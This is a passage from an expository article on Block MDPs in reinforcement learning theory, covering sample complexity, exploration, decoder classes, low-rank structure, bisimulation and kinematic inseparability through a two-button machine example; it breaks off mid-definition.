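# Block MDPs: reinforcement learning when a few hidden states lie behind rich observations

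## Why does reinforcement learning struggle when every observation looks new?

A Block Markov decision process, or Block MDP, is a mathematical model of an environment that has a few hidden states but produces a very large number of different observations. A rough example is a robot in a building with six rooms. Where the robot can go next depends on which room it is in, but its camera hardly ever records the same image twice. The model belongs to the theory of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford (2016) used environments of this kind in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations* as their simplest example of a rich-observation problem that an algorithm can learn. Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2019) named the model in *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent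 State Decoding*.

The best-understood reinforcement learning algorithms keep a record for each situation and update it whenever that situation recurs. When the observations are camera images, hardly any image appears twice, so each record holds almost no data.

### Agents, rewards and states

An agent is whatever makes the decisions, such as a robot's control program. At each step it receives an observation, picks an action and collects a numerical reward. The agent interacts with the environment in episodes of a fixed length H, called the horizon, and the environment restarts after each one. A policy is a rule for choosing actions from what the agent has observed, and its value is its average total reward per episode. In the standard account given by *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), the agent's goal is a policy with the highest expected sum of rewards.

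Theorists usually model the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ next. The agent sees the state at every step but does not know the probabilities in advance. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on the earlier history. Chess comes close to this, because the position on the board, whose turn it is and a few other details determine what can happen next, whatever moves led there. Because of the Markov property, at least one optimal policy depends only on the current state and the step number.

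A tabular method exploits this by keeping a separate entry for every state-action pair, often an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows if the agent takes a in s and acts as well as possible from then on. The correct entry equals r(s, a) plus the average, over possible next states s′, of the largest entry in the row for s′. Once the entries are accurate, the agent finds the row for its current state and takes the action with the largest entry.

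### A machine with two states and two million displays

A machine has two hidden states, L and R, and two buttons. "Stay" keeps the current state and "flip" switches to the other. Every episode starts in L and lasts H presses, and each press made while the machine is in R gives a reward of 1. The best policy is to flip once and then stay, which gives a total reward of H − 1.

The agent sees a display of 21 binary pixels. The same pixel always shows the state, dark for L and lit for R. The machine sets the other 20 at random at every step. Nobody tells the agent which pixel matters, or that any of them does.

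There are 2 latent states here and 2²¹ = 2,097,152 possible observations. A table over latent states would have 2 × 2 = 4 entries. A table over observations would have 4,194,304 entries, which are the same four numbers, each repeated about a million times.

The display is a valid MDP state because the current display and the button pressed determine the probabilities for the next display, and the past adds no information. The theory of tabular learning therefore applies to the machine unchanged, and its guarantees are true but useless. An agent that presses buttons at random would visit all four latent entries in eight or nine presses on average, but would need more than 60 million to visit every entry of the large table. After 10,000 presses, the chance that the next display already has an entry is still below one per cent.

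### What a table costs

Sample complexity measures this difficulty as the number of episodes an algorithm needs to return, with high probability, a policy whose value is within a tolerance ε of the best possible. An upper bound on this number is called a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee, and Steier (2025) surveys such guarantees in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*.

In tabular learning with S states, A actions, H steps per episode and rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, about S·A·H³/ε² episodes suffice to find a policy within ε of optimal, up to logarithmic factors. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) proved this in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm estimates a table of transition probabilities whose size grows with S², which made it hard to prove that the number of episodes grows only in proportion to S. Earlier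 analyses of such algorithms reached the same rate only after a warm-up period that grew much faster than S.

No algorithm can do better across all MDPs of a given size. Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, proved a lower bound of the same order by building a family of environments in which one good choice lies hidden. The agent waits in a starting state for as long as it likes, then walks down a tree of states to a leaf, where a coin flip sends it either to a state that pays for the rest of the episode or to one that pays nothing. At one particular leaf, at one particular step, one particular action tilts the coin slightly. That makes roughly H·S·A places where the advantage could be, and each episode tests only one. Since the good state pays on the order of H, a difference of ε in value corresponds to a tilt of about ε/H,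 and telling a coin with that tilt from a fair one takes on the order of H²/ε² flips. Multiplying the two gives H³·S·A/ε². (If the rules of the environment cannot change from step to step, one factor of H drops out.)

For the machine with H = 10 and ε = 1, the upper bound is 4,000 episodes if we count latent states and about 4.2 billion if we count displays. The formula leaves out constants and logarithms, so neither figure is a forecast, but the ratio between them, 1,048,576, is still meaningful.

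The lower bound describes the worst case, such as the tree, where what the agent learns at one leaf gives it no information about any other. In the machine, by contrast, a million displays are interchangeable. Du and colleagues conclude that a dependence on the number of observed states is unavoidable unless one assumes some structure, and research on Block MDPs builds on that exception.

### Exploration, and why counting fails

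An agent that always repeats what has worked so far will miss anything better that it has not tried. Exploration means taking actions to find out what they do. Tabular theory provides good algorithms for this. A typical one is optimistic. It assigns a high value to any state-action pair it has tried only a few times, which leads it to try that pair again, and the optimism fades with more visits.

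All of that depends on telling familiar states from unfamiliar ones. On the machine, nearly every display has a visit count of zero, so the optimistic bonus is the same almost everywhere and doesn't guide exploration.

Practitioners often drop the bookkeeping and explore at random. The most common method, ε-greedy (this ε is a probability, unrelated to the tolerance above), usually takes the action that currently looks best and otherwise takes a random one. It is simple and works on many tasks, but it can fail badly. Suppose a reward arrives only after ten correct presses in a row, the agent's current estimates favour the wrong one of two buttons at each step, and it acts at random one time in ten. It then presses correctly with probability 0.05 at each step and completes the sequence about once in ten trillion episodes. Pressing at random throughout would complete it about once in 1,024.

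*Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Dann, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) analyzes when epsilon-greedy exploration is good enough. It defines a quantity α that is large when some better policy is so close to the agent's current one that a few random deviations are enough to reveal it. The number of episodes needed grows with 1/α². In the worst case, α shrinks like (ε/A)^(H/2), so the number of episodes grows exponentially with the horizon H. On many practical problems, though, each small improvement shows up in the reward and α stays large. This seems to explain the successes on video games, perhaps too easily, but it also gives reason to expect trouble when horizons are long and rewards are rare.

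Current agents still struggle under those conditions. In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026), two standard deep-learning agents, DQN and A2C, were tested on DeepSea, a small grid with its reward at the end of a single path. They solved it in most runs up to a depth of 12 and became unreliable beyond that. Systematic exploration with sparse rewards "remains poorly understood", according to *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026).

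### Sharing what the agent learns

Function approximation replaces the oversized table with a formula that has adjustable parameters, often a neural network, which takes an observation as input and returns an estimate. Adjusting the parameters after one observation also changes the estimates for many others, including ones the agent has never seen.

On the machine, this can greatly reduce the data needed. Suppose the learner considers only 21 candidate rules, each of which reads the state off a different pixel, and is given displays with the correct label, L or R. A wrong pixel matches the label half the time by chance, so it matches ten labels in a row with probability 1/1,024. There are 20 wrong pixels, so the chance that any of them matches all ten is below two per cent. Ten examples are therefore usually enough to find the right pixel, whereas a table would need two million rows. *Exploration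 is Harder than Prediction* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2024) gives the general rule that the number of examples needed for good prediction grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate rules and does not depend on the number of possible observations.

But the agent never sees the labels L and R. It sees rewards, which can stand in for labels only once it has reached some, and the examples it learns from depend on how it has acted. Golowich and colleagues contrast prediction, a static problem with a given stream of data, with reinforcement learning, where the learner produces its own data and must keep changing its policy to reach most of the environment. A network that generalises perfectly across everything the agent has seen still has no information about a reward at the end of a path the agent has never taken.

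Good features do not guarantee efficient learning. *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2019) proves that an agent can need exponentially many episodes even when a linear function of known features predicts the best policy perfectly, with a margin. *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (Wang, Wang and Kakade, 2021) proves that even when the correct values Q(s, a) are exactly linear in d known features and the best action beats the runner-up by a constant amount, the number of samples needed can be exponential in the smaller of d and H.

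In this construction, every action has at least an even chance of sending the agent to a dead end, and one action, unknown to the agent, is the best. The agent can identify it only by trying it or by surviving to the last step. Trying it is very unlikely because there are exponentially many actions, and surviving is very unlikely because every step risks the dead end. If the agent could restart from any state it liked, a polynomial number of samples would be enough. The features are equally good in both settings, so the difficulty lies in reaching the informative states. The proof relies on an exponential number of actions, so it doesn't apply to environments with only a few, but it shows that good features are not sufficient in general.

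### When the observation does not reveal the state

The machine's display always contains enough information to identify the state, even if the agent cannot yet read it. Many sensors provide less information. The general model for such cases is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It adds to an MDP a probability distribution over observations for each state, and the agent sees only the observations. An MDP is the special case in which the observation reveals the state.

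Suppose the informative pixel burns out, so the display shows only 20 random pixels. An agent that looks only at the current display can no longer do well, but an agent with a memory can, because it knows that the episode began in L and can count its own flips. In a POMDP the best policy generally depends on the entire history, and the number of possible histories multiplies with every step. Treating observations as states does not solve this problem. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), in *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey*, point out that the resulting problem is no longer Markov and that Q-learning, the standard method for updating the entries Q(s, a), may oscillate instead of converging.

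Besides requiring memory, POMDPs are hard to solve. Computing the best policy is PSPACE-complete even when all the probabilities are known, which makes it as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022, *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?*). Learning can also require a huge amount of data. Krishnamurthy and colleagues constructed POMDPs with only 2H states in which any algorithm needs on the order of A^H/ε² episodes. The agent's observations during an episode don't show whether it is doing well, so it has to test the A^H action sequences more or less one at a time. With two actions (A = 2) and 50 steps (H = 50), there are about 10¹⁵ sequences.

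Having few hidden states is therefore not enough to avoid this problem. Function approximation is not enough either, because the same paper proves the same bound for an agent that starts with a set of candidate value functions that includes the correct one.

These worst cases depend on observations that carry almost no information about the state. Liu and colleagues show that learning becomes feasible, in terms of data, once observations are informative enough. Block MDPs are the most favourable case, because a single observation always determines the state. If the agent knew how to infer the state from an observation, only the small latent problem would remain, which for the machine means four entries. But it has to learn how to do that from displays it collects while it is still learning how to explore.

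## What does a Block MDP assume?

Du and colleagues define a Block MDP with a finite set of latent states, a finite set of actions and a set of observations, which may be infinite. The transition probability p(s′ | s, a) is the chance of moving from latent state s to latent state s′ when the agent takes action a. The emission map q(x | s) is the chance that latent state s produces observation x, or a density if observations are continuous. Every episode starts in the same latent state. At each step the environment draws an observation x from q(· | s), the agent sees x but never s and picks an action a, and the environment draws the next latent state from p(· | s, a).

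So far this is an ordinary POMDP. A Block MDP adds the block assumption, which says that no observation can come from two different latent states. The observations therefore split into disjoint blocks, each containing everything that one latent state can produce. This means a function f*, the true decoder, maps every observation to the latent state that produced it. The agent does not know f*. *Nearly Optimal Latent State Decoding in Block MDPs* (2022) instead includes the decoder in the definition of the model, alongside p and q, which is equivalent.

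Du and colleagues add a convention that each latent state can occur at only one step of the episode. Any environment fits this convention once we attach the step number to the state. With H = 10, the two-state machine has 20 latent states, two for each step.

Researchers used this model before it had a name. Du and colleagues list three earlier papers that assume it: Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2016), Azizzadenesheli, Lazaric and Anandkumar (2016), and Dann, Jiang and colleagues (2018). However, Krishnamurthy and colleagues study a broader class in which disjoint blocks are only one case. Du and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the 2018 paper never states the assumption. That paper requires only that the best policy and its values depend on the current observation alone, which is most plausible when the blocks are disjoint.

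The assumption suits a robot whose camera image always identifies its position, and many video games, where the pixels are enough to work out what is in the game's memory. It fails in a building with two identical corridors. One remedy is to treat everything the agent has seen so far as a single observation, as *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (Misra, Henaff and colleagues, 2019) does in a Minecraft example. If the current observation and a fixed number M of previous steps are enough to identify the state, the environment is what *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Dynamical Systems* (2022) calls M-step decodable. A Block MDP is the case M = 0.

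Observations from the same block need not look alike. Two displays of the machine can share a state while differing in 20 of their 21 pixels, and two displays that differ in only one pixel can have different states. The definition does require each observation to be drawn afresh from the current state's distribution. If one of the machine's irrelevant pixels usually kept its value from one press to the next, its current value would help predict the next display. That value would then have to count as part of the latent state, and the machine would have four latent states instead of two. With ten such pixels, it would have 2,048 latent states.

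### Why the current observation is enough

Suppose the agent sees x and takes action a. The latent state is f*(x), so the next latent state is s′ with probability p(s′ | f*(x), a), and s′ then produces x′ with probability q(x′ | s′). Adding up over all the ways to arrive at x′ gives

P(x′ | x, a) = Σ q(x′ | s′) · p(s′ | f*(x), a), summed over all s′.

Only one latent state can produce x′, namely f*(x′), so every other term is zero and the sum reduces to

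P(x′ | x, a) = q(x′ | f*(x′)) · p(f*(x′) | f*(x), a).

The right-hand side depends only on the current observation, the action and the next observation, so the observations of any Block MDP are Markov, as the machine's displays were.

Suppose the machine's "flip" button wears out, so that it switches the state with probability 0.9 and otherwise does nothing. Each latent state still produces 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 displays, all equally likely. The agent sees a display with the state pixel dark, which means L, and presses "flip". Each display in the other block then appears next with probability 0.9/2²⁰, a little under one in a million, and each display in the same block with probability 0.1/2²⁰. A full table of these probabilities has a row for each of the 4,194,304 pairs of display and button and a column for each next display, which makes 8.8 trillion entries. These entries take only four different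 values (0, 0.1, 0.9 and 1, each divided by 2²⁰), and the table of transitions between latent states has just eight entries.

In a general POMDP the sum does not reduce, because several latent states are possible given x, and the agent has to use its history to judge how likely each one is. Suppose the state pixel is faulty and shows the wrong state one time in five. Every episode starts in L, so an agent that sees a lit pixel at the first step knows that the pixel is wrong. If it presses "stay", the next pixel will be lit with probability 0.2. Another agent sees the same lit display just after its first "flip". The state is now R with probability 0.97, so if this agent also presses "stay", the next pixel will be lit with probability 0.78. The two probabilities differ only because the agents have different histories.

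### What goes wrong when states share an observation

The exponential lower bound for POMDPs comes from two propositions by Krishnamurthy and colleagues. Both concern POMDPs with at least two actions and 2H latent states, and hold for any tolerance ε between 0 and √(1/8), about 0.35.

Proposition 1 is about reactive policies, which choose an action from the current observation alone. For any algorithm, there is such a POMDP and a set of A^H reactive policies for which the algorithm must run more than c·A^H/ε² episodes, where c is a positive constant, to have more than a two-in-three chance of returning a policy within ε of the best in the set. Proposition 2 replaces the policies with A^H candidate value functions, which may use the whole history, and gives the same bound for coming within ε of the best policy overall.

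One construction proves both. At each step there is a good state and a bad state, and both produce the same single observation. In the good state, one action leads to the next good state and every other action leads to the bad one, from which the agent can't return. The only reward comes at the end, with probability 1/2 + ε if every action was right and 1/2 otherwise. The agent therefore has A^H action sequences to compare. The constant in the proof is 1/72, so with two actions, 20 steps and ε = 0.1, an algorithm can still fail one time in three after 1.4 million episodes.

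If the good and bad states have different observations, the environment becomes a small tabular problem with 2H states. For H = 20 steps and two actions, the agent has to learn about 80 state-action pairs instead of about a million action sequences.

Du and colleagues cite the two propositions to support their claim that the block assumption, though it looks severe, is necessary for efficient learning if the reward may depend arbitrarily on the latent state. This seems slightly too strong. The construction covers only the extreme case in which the paired states share their only observation, and it doesn't show what happens when they overlap less. Krishnamurthy and colleagues use a weaker condition, which allows two latent states to produce the same observation if, given that observation, each action has the same long-run value in both. They prove that a polynomial number of episodes is then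 enough, if transitions are deterministic and the learner's set of value functions contains the correct one.

The remark about arbitrary rewards has some merit. If we may attach any reward to any latent state, we can always choose rewards that give two overlapping states different values, so the weaker condition holds for every choice of rewards only when the blocks are disjoint. But some overlap is tolerable even with arbitrary rewards, as the result of Liu and colleagues on informative observations implies. The propositions prove only that the overlap must be limited somehow, and disjoint blocks are the simplest limit.

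### The decoder class

The agent searches for the true decoder f* in a decoder class, a set of candidate functions from observations to latent states. Du and colleagues mention generalised linear models, neural networks and ensembles of decision trees as possible classes. The guarantees require realizability, meaning that the class contains f*.

If the class allowed any assignment of displays to states, knowing the states behind a million displays would not help the agent identify the state behind a new one. After pressing the worn button, for example, it could not tell from a new display whether the flip had worked.

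With a restricted class, the logarithm of the number of candidates sets the amount of data, and the counting that worked for the machine's 21 single-pixel rules extends to much larger classes. A decoder that is wrong on at least 1% of observations agrees with n independent labelled examples with probability at most 0.99ⁿ. If the class contains N decoders, the chance that any of the bad ones survives is at most N · 0.99ⁿ. For a billion candidates, about 2,400 examples push this below 5%. For a billion billion candidates, about 4,400 are enough. The number of possible observations plays no part. (For infinite classes, theorists replace the logarithm of N with other measures of how rich the class is.)

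If we don't restrict the decoder class, the logarithm of its size again depends on the number of observations. The machine has 2,097,152 displays and two states, so there are 2 to the power 2,097,152 possible decoders, with a natural logarithm of about 1.45 million. If we allow only the 21 rules that each read one pixel, the logarithm is about 3. The choice of decoder class therefore encodes prior knowledge about observations, and the logarithm measures how much is left to learn.

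In the course notes *Lecture 12*, Krishnamurthy (2022) considers all functions that decode an observation into a latent state and then look up a value in a table over latent states and actions. The statistical complexity of this set is about S·A + log |F|, where S is the number of latent states, A the number of actions and |F| the size of the decoder class. The first term comes from the table and the second from the decoder. For the machine, the sum is roughly 4 + 3. Krishnamurthy adds that because the latent-state labels are missing, an algorithm has to construct a substitute from what the agent observes.

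Realizability can fail without warning. Suppose the machine's state is R exactly when pixels 3 and 8 differ, but the class still contains only the 21 single-pixel rules. Each pixel on its own is then unrelated to the state, so every candidate is right half the time, and a guarantee that assumes the class contains f* no longer applies. Adding a rule for each pair of pixels fixes this and brings the class to 231 candidates. The class is then 11 times as large but doesn't need much more data, because the data requirement grows with the logarithm of the class size, which rises only from 3.0 to 5.4. Large classes are therefore attractive statistically, but searching them may take a long time, which the logarithm does not measure.

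Krishnamurthy and colleagues, and later Dann, Jiang and colleagues, instead assume that the learner's function class contains the optimal value function, and they do not mention a decoder. Du and colleagues consider the two assumptions not directly comparable, but think both are reasonable if the functions in question first map an observation to a hidden state and then look up the result in a table.

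### How many latent states are there?

Data cannot always determine how many latent states a Block MDP has. Misra and colleagues give an example with three states and one action, in which they split the second state in two. One half gets a set of observations that the original state produces 80% of the time, and the other half gets the rest. Both halves lead to the same next states with the same probabilities, and the environment enters them in the ratio 80 to 20. The result is a valid Block MDP with four states, and no experiment can distinguish it from the one with three.

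Splitting a hidden state can leave P(x′ | x, a) unchanged. Suppose we split the machine's state R by its second pixel, so that R₁ produces only displays with that pixel lit and R₂ only displays with it dark. Pressing "flip" in L then leads to each half with probability 0.45, and each half spreads its probability over 2¹⁹ displays instead of 2²⁰. Each display in either half therefore has probability 0.45/2¹⁹ = 0.9/2²⁰, the same as before the split.

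Any MDP is a Block MDP if we treat every observation as its own latent state and use the identity function as the decoder. But the model is only useful when there are few latent states, so we want the smallest description. Misra and colleagues call a Block MDP canonical if two observations share a latent state exactly when they are kinematically inseparable, meaning that they can't be distinguished by what leads to them or by what follows them. Observations from the same latent state are always kinematically inseparable, so grouping observations this way never produces more latent states than we started with. Requiring the canonical form excludes no environments, because it only determines which of several equivalent descriptions we use.

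### Block MDPs as low-rank MDPs

There is also a measure of size that splitting does not affect. An MDP is low-rank if its transition probabilities factor as

P(x′ | x, a) = ⟨φ(x, a), μ(x′)⟩,

where φ and μ are functions that return vectors of some small length d, and the brackets stand for the inner product (multiply the vectors entry by entry and add up). Equivalently, the huge table with a row for each pair (x, a) and a column for each x′ has rank at most d.

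In every Block MDP, the transition probability is an inner product of two vectors, φ(x, a) and μ(x′). *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Block MDPs* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2022) gives both explicitly. Each has one entry for every pair of latent state and action, so its length is S·A. The vector φ(x, a) is 1 in the entry for (f*(x), a), where f*(x) is the latent state behind x, and 0 everywhere else. The entry of μ(x′) for (s, a) is the probability of seeing x′ after taking a in s. The inner product is therefore the probability of seeing x′ after taking a in f*(x).

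The vector entries for the worn machine are in the order (L, stay), (L, flip), (R, stay), (R, flip). φ is (0, 1, 0, 0) for a dark display and the button "flip", and μ is (0, 0.9, 1, 0.1)/2²⁰ for a lit next display. Their inner product is 0.9/2²⁰, which is the correct transition probability.

Feature vectors of length S·A are longer than necessary, because the rank of a Block MDP is at most S, as Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2020) observe in *FLAMBE*. The probability of moving from x to x′ under action a is the inner product of two vectors with S entries each. The first, φ(x, a), lists the probabilities of the next latent states, and the second, μ(x′), lists the probability that each latent state produces x′. For the machine, φ is (0.1, 0.9) and μ is (0, 1/2²⁰), which gives the same answer with two entries instead of four. Splitting R into R₁ and R₂ raises S to 3 and S·A to 6, but the rank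 of the table stays at 2 because the table has not changed.

A low-rank MDP can need far more latent states than its rank. Agarwal and colleagues prove that for any d of at least 2 and any number M, there is an environment with M observations that is low-rank with dimension d, yet needs M latent states when written as a Block MDP. For example, suppose the next observation always comes from one of two fixed distributions, and the current observation x determines the probability w(x) of using the first. Two numbers, w(x) and 1 − w(x), are enough for φ, so the rank is 2. But if w(x) is different for each of a thousand observations, no two have the same distribution over next observations, so each needs its own latent state. Steier describes a Block MDP as needing hard boundaries between discrete states, while a low-rank MDP allows its structure to vary smoothly.

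The link is useful because algorithms for low-rank MDPs also work on Block MDPs, and because efficient linear methods exist for the case where φ is known. When φ is unknown, the learner again needs a class that contains it. Agarwal and colleagues show that low rank without realizability cannot give guarantees that are independent of the number of observations. Their method also needs a class that contains μ, which describes how the observations arise. Zhang, Song and colleagues avoid that requirement, since a model of how images arise could be very complex. On the machine, a decoder has to find one pixel, whereas a model of the emissions has to describe all 21. (Block MDPs also have low Bellman rank, a still broader condition, under which learning is feasible in terms of data.)

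### Rewards on states and rewards on observations

The definition at the start of this section leaves out rewards because Du and colleagues' first aim is to learn how to reach every latent state. They treat rewards separately, with two options.

In the first option, the reward depends only on the latent state and the action, as in the original machine. The best policy is then a function of the latent state, so the agent decodes each observation and takes the best action for the decoded state. If the learned decoder and the learned transition probabilities are slightly wrong, the loss in total reward is at most on the order of H times the sum of the two errors. Krishnamurthy's course notes describe this option as a common assumption.

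In the second, the reward depends on the observation itself. If the machine rewarded "stay" in R only when pixel 2 was lit and "flip" only when it was dark, the best button would depend on pixel 2, at least on the last press. A perfect decoder maps all displays from R to the same state, so it discards the value of pixel 2. Splitting R into R₁ and R₂ would make the reward depend only on the latent state again, but it would add a state that could not be detected from observed transitions. If the reward depended on all 20 of the other pixels in some complicated way, splitting would recreate the large table.

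Whether rewards depend on the latent state or on the observation makes a large difference in an episode with one step and one latent state. If they depend on the latent state, the observation is irrelevant and the agent only has to find the best of A actions. If they depend on the observation x, the episode is a contextual bandit, the standard model for problems such as choosing which article to show to which reader, and all the difficulty comes from how the reward varies with x.

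Misra and colleagues allow the general version, in which the reward may depend on the current observation, the action and the next observation. The latent states still help the agent explore, because policies that reach all of them also collect data from every block. But the agent must fit a policy or a value function that reads the observations directly, which requires a further assumption. Misra and colleagues assume that, for any way of acting later in the episode, the set of candidate policies contains one that picks the best current action for every observation.

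## Which observations should an agent treat as the same state?

The agent on the two-button machine never sees the labels L and R, so it cannot check a candidate decoder against the truth. It needs a rule for grouping observations that relies only on the displays, actions and rewards it has experienced, and their order. A good rule groups two displays together exactly when they come from the same latent state. It also has to work early on, when the agent has seen only part of the environment.

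### Keeping what helps to redraw the image

An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks, one that compresses an observation into a short code and another that reconstructs the observation from the code alone. Engineers usually call the second network a decoder, but that word means something else in a Block MDP. Training minimizes the difference between the reconstruction and the original, and the agent then treats observations with the same code as the same state.

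Misra and colleagues show how this goes wrong on observations like the machine's, where one bit gives the state and the rest are coin flips. A one-bit code can distinguish two states, but suppose the agent has spent 90% of its time in L, as it might if it has barely explored. If the code stores the state pixel, the second network gets 10 of the 20 noise pixels wrong on average. If the code stores a noise pixel, the network averages 9.5 errors on the other 19 and another 0.1 from always painting the state pixel dark, for a total of 9.6, so storing noise gives fewer errors. The state pixel carries about 0.47 bits of information, compared with 1 for each noise pixel. Even if the agent visited L and R equally often, the state pixel would only tie with each noise pixel.

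A code that combines pixels redraws the display better but is no better at finding the state. Suppose the code records whether most of the 20 noise pixels are lit, and the second network paints all 20 to match. The average error falls to about 8.3 pixels, but the code contains no information about the state. A longer code doesn't help much either. If it stores whole pixels, it stores the state pixel last, so it needs all 21 bits to include the state, and then every display is its own group.

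This problem is worse during exploration, because the agent has rarely seen the states it most needs to discover. When it spends 99% of its time in L, the state pixel carries only 0.08 bits of information.

Reconstruction favours whatever accounts for most of the image, which is sometimes the state. If entering R lit up 20 pixels instead of one, storing the state would prevent two errors on average, more than storing the vote over noise pixels would, so the best one-bit code would store the state. Misra and colleagues accept that their examples concern the worst case and don't show that autoencoders fail in practice.

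### Keeping what reveals the last action

The buttons do not affect the noise pixels, which suggests a different training task. Some curiosity-based exploration methods train a network to predict which action the agent took between two consecutive observations, and group observations by the information this prediction requires. This works on the machine, because the agent pressed "flip" if the state pixel changed and "stay" if it did not. The noise pixels do not help with the prediction, however rarely the agent visits R.

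Misra and colleagues give an environment in which the same rule fails. Each episode starts at random in s1 or s2, and the agent has two actions, a1 and a2. Action a1 leads from s1 to s3 and from s2 to s4. Action a2 leads from s1 to s5 and from s2 to s6. At the next step, s3 and s6 lead to s7, while s4 and s5 lead to s8.

To guess the first action, the network only has to distinguish s3 and s4, which the agent reaches by taking a1, from s5 and s6, which it reaches by taking a2, so it can merge s3 with s4 and s5 with s6. The second action is always a1 on routes through s3 or s4 and always a2 on routes through s5 or s6, so the network can guess it from the previous observation alone. It can therefore also merge s7 with s8 and still guess both actions perfectly.

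Now the agent looks for a policy that reaches the merged group {s7, s8} as often as possible. One such policy takes a1 in s1 and s3, and a2 in s2 and s6. It ends in s7 every time, so it reaches the group with probability 1 but never visits s8. If the environment's only reward lies beyond s8, the agent will miss it, even though by its own measure it has explored the group completely.

Du and colleagues use a stronger task, in which the learner predicts the previous group as well as the previous action. This fails in the same environment because the start is random and nothing comes before s1 and s2, so the learner cannot separate them. Then s3 and s4 have the same previous group and the same previous action, so they merge too, and the mistake carries over to s7 and s8. Du and colleagues assume that every episode starts in the same state, which rules this example out.

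Merging states can also hurt an agent that chooses its actions by group. Misra and colleagues describe a second environment in which the agent must take one action in s1 and the other in s2 to reach a certain pair of states. A policy based only on the group {s1, s2} succeeds at most half the time, while one based on the observation always succeeds. With ten such choices in a row, the group-based policy succeeds in about one in a thousand episodes.

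### Keeping what affects the reward

Bisimulation is an older and stricter idea. *Reinforcement Learning under Latent Dynamics* (2024) defines it so that two states may share a group only if, for every action, they give the same reward and have the same total probability of moving into each group. Because this condition depends on the groups themselves, one has to check a whole grouping at once.

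The machine's two blocks, L and R, satisfy the bisimulation condition. Displays with a lit state pixel all give a reward of 1 per press and lead to the two blocks with the same probabilities, whatever the noise pixels show. L and R cannot be merged, because a press earns a reward in R but not in L. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a model built on a bisimulation is guaranteed to recover the optimal policy. Such a model can also ignore distractions. These properties appeal to designers of deep-learning agents that have to cope with moving backgrounds.

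Without the reward, though, the definition hardly constrains the grouping. Putting all two million displays in one group would satisfy it, because they all give zero reward and move to that same group with probability 1. An agent that has not yet found any reward has the same problem even if a reward exists, since everything it has seen is consistent with a single group.

A graded version of the idea shows how the collapse happens. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, use the bisimulation metric, a distance between states that is zero when they are bisimilar:

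d(s, t) = max over a of [ (1 − c) · |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + c · W(s, t, a) ].

Here R is the reward, c is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of the future, and W is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions over next states. W is the smallest average distance d between partners that any pairing of the possible next states of s and t can achieve. On the machine, "stay" leaves states L and R unchanged, so W = d(L, R) and the equation becomes d = (1 − c) + c·d, which gives d = 1. If state R gives no reward, the equation becomes d = c·d, and the only solution is 0.

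When rewards are rare, the distance between two different states can be very small. Suppose each step has a good state and a bad state. One action in the good state leads to the next good state, everything else leads to a bad state, and the only reward is 1 in the last good state. Fifty steps before the last, the distance between good and bad is (1 − c)·c⁵⁰. With c = 0.9 this is about 0.0005, compared with 0.1 at the last step. The two states are still distinct in theory, but a neural network has to learn this small difference from a reward that the agent may never have collected.

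Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong find that agents which learn the grouping and the policy together can, for this reason, merge states too early. A related distance, defined for one fixed policy, limits how much the values of two states can differ. If the learned distance shrinks to zero everywhere, the agent has no basis for preferring one state to another. The two researchers add a bonus for reaching places where the agent's predictions fail, and train the code so that the last action can be recovered from it. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) replaces the difference in rewards with a difference in predicted rewards, and proves that the average distance then stays above zero where rewards are absent. This keeps the agent from merging all states, but does not guarantee that the states it keeps apart are the ones that matter.

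Even when rewards are plentiful, finding a bisimulation can take an enormous amount of data. *Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning using Linearly Combined Model Ensembles* (2019) considers a learner with N candidate groupings, one of which is a bisimulation with only 2H groups. No algorithm can guarantee success with a number of episodes that is polynomial in the size of the small problem and grows only as N^α for some α < 1. With a billion candidates, the learner can need on the order of a billion episodes, whereas the number needed to choose a decoder in a Block MDP depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates, which is about 21.

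That result concerns environments in general, and a Block MDP has more structure. Suppose a known bisimulation sorts a Block MDP's many latent states into a few groups. *Reinforcement Learning under Latent Dynamics* lists as an open question whether an algorithm could then learn with an amount of data that depends only on the number of groups. The question is open because the known hard examples do not apply and the known algorithms do not extend easily.

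### Keeping what the agent can reach and what follows

Kinematic inseparability, which Misra and colleagues introduced, does not use rewards. It avoids the collapse in a different way, by comparing probabilities of individual observations, whereas bisimulation compares probabilities of groups of observations. Its definition has two parts.

Two observations x₁ and x₂ are forward inseparable if, for every action, they have the same probability distribution over next observations: P(x″ | x₁, a) = P(x″ | x₂, a) for all a and x″. This condition no longer allows all displays to be grouped together, because "stay" always leads from a lit display to a lit one but never from a dark display to a lit one.

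Backward inseparability asks where the agent came from. Let u be any distribution over pairs of previous observation and action that gives every pair some probability. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the pair was (x, a), given that the agent now sees x′, is

P_u(x, a | x′) = P(x′ | x, a)·u(x, a) / Σ P(x′ | y, b)·u(y, b), summed over all pairs (y, b).

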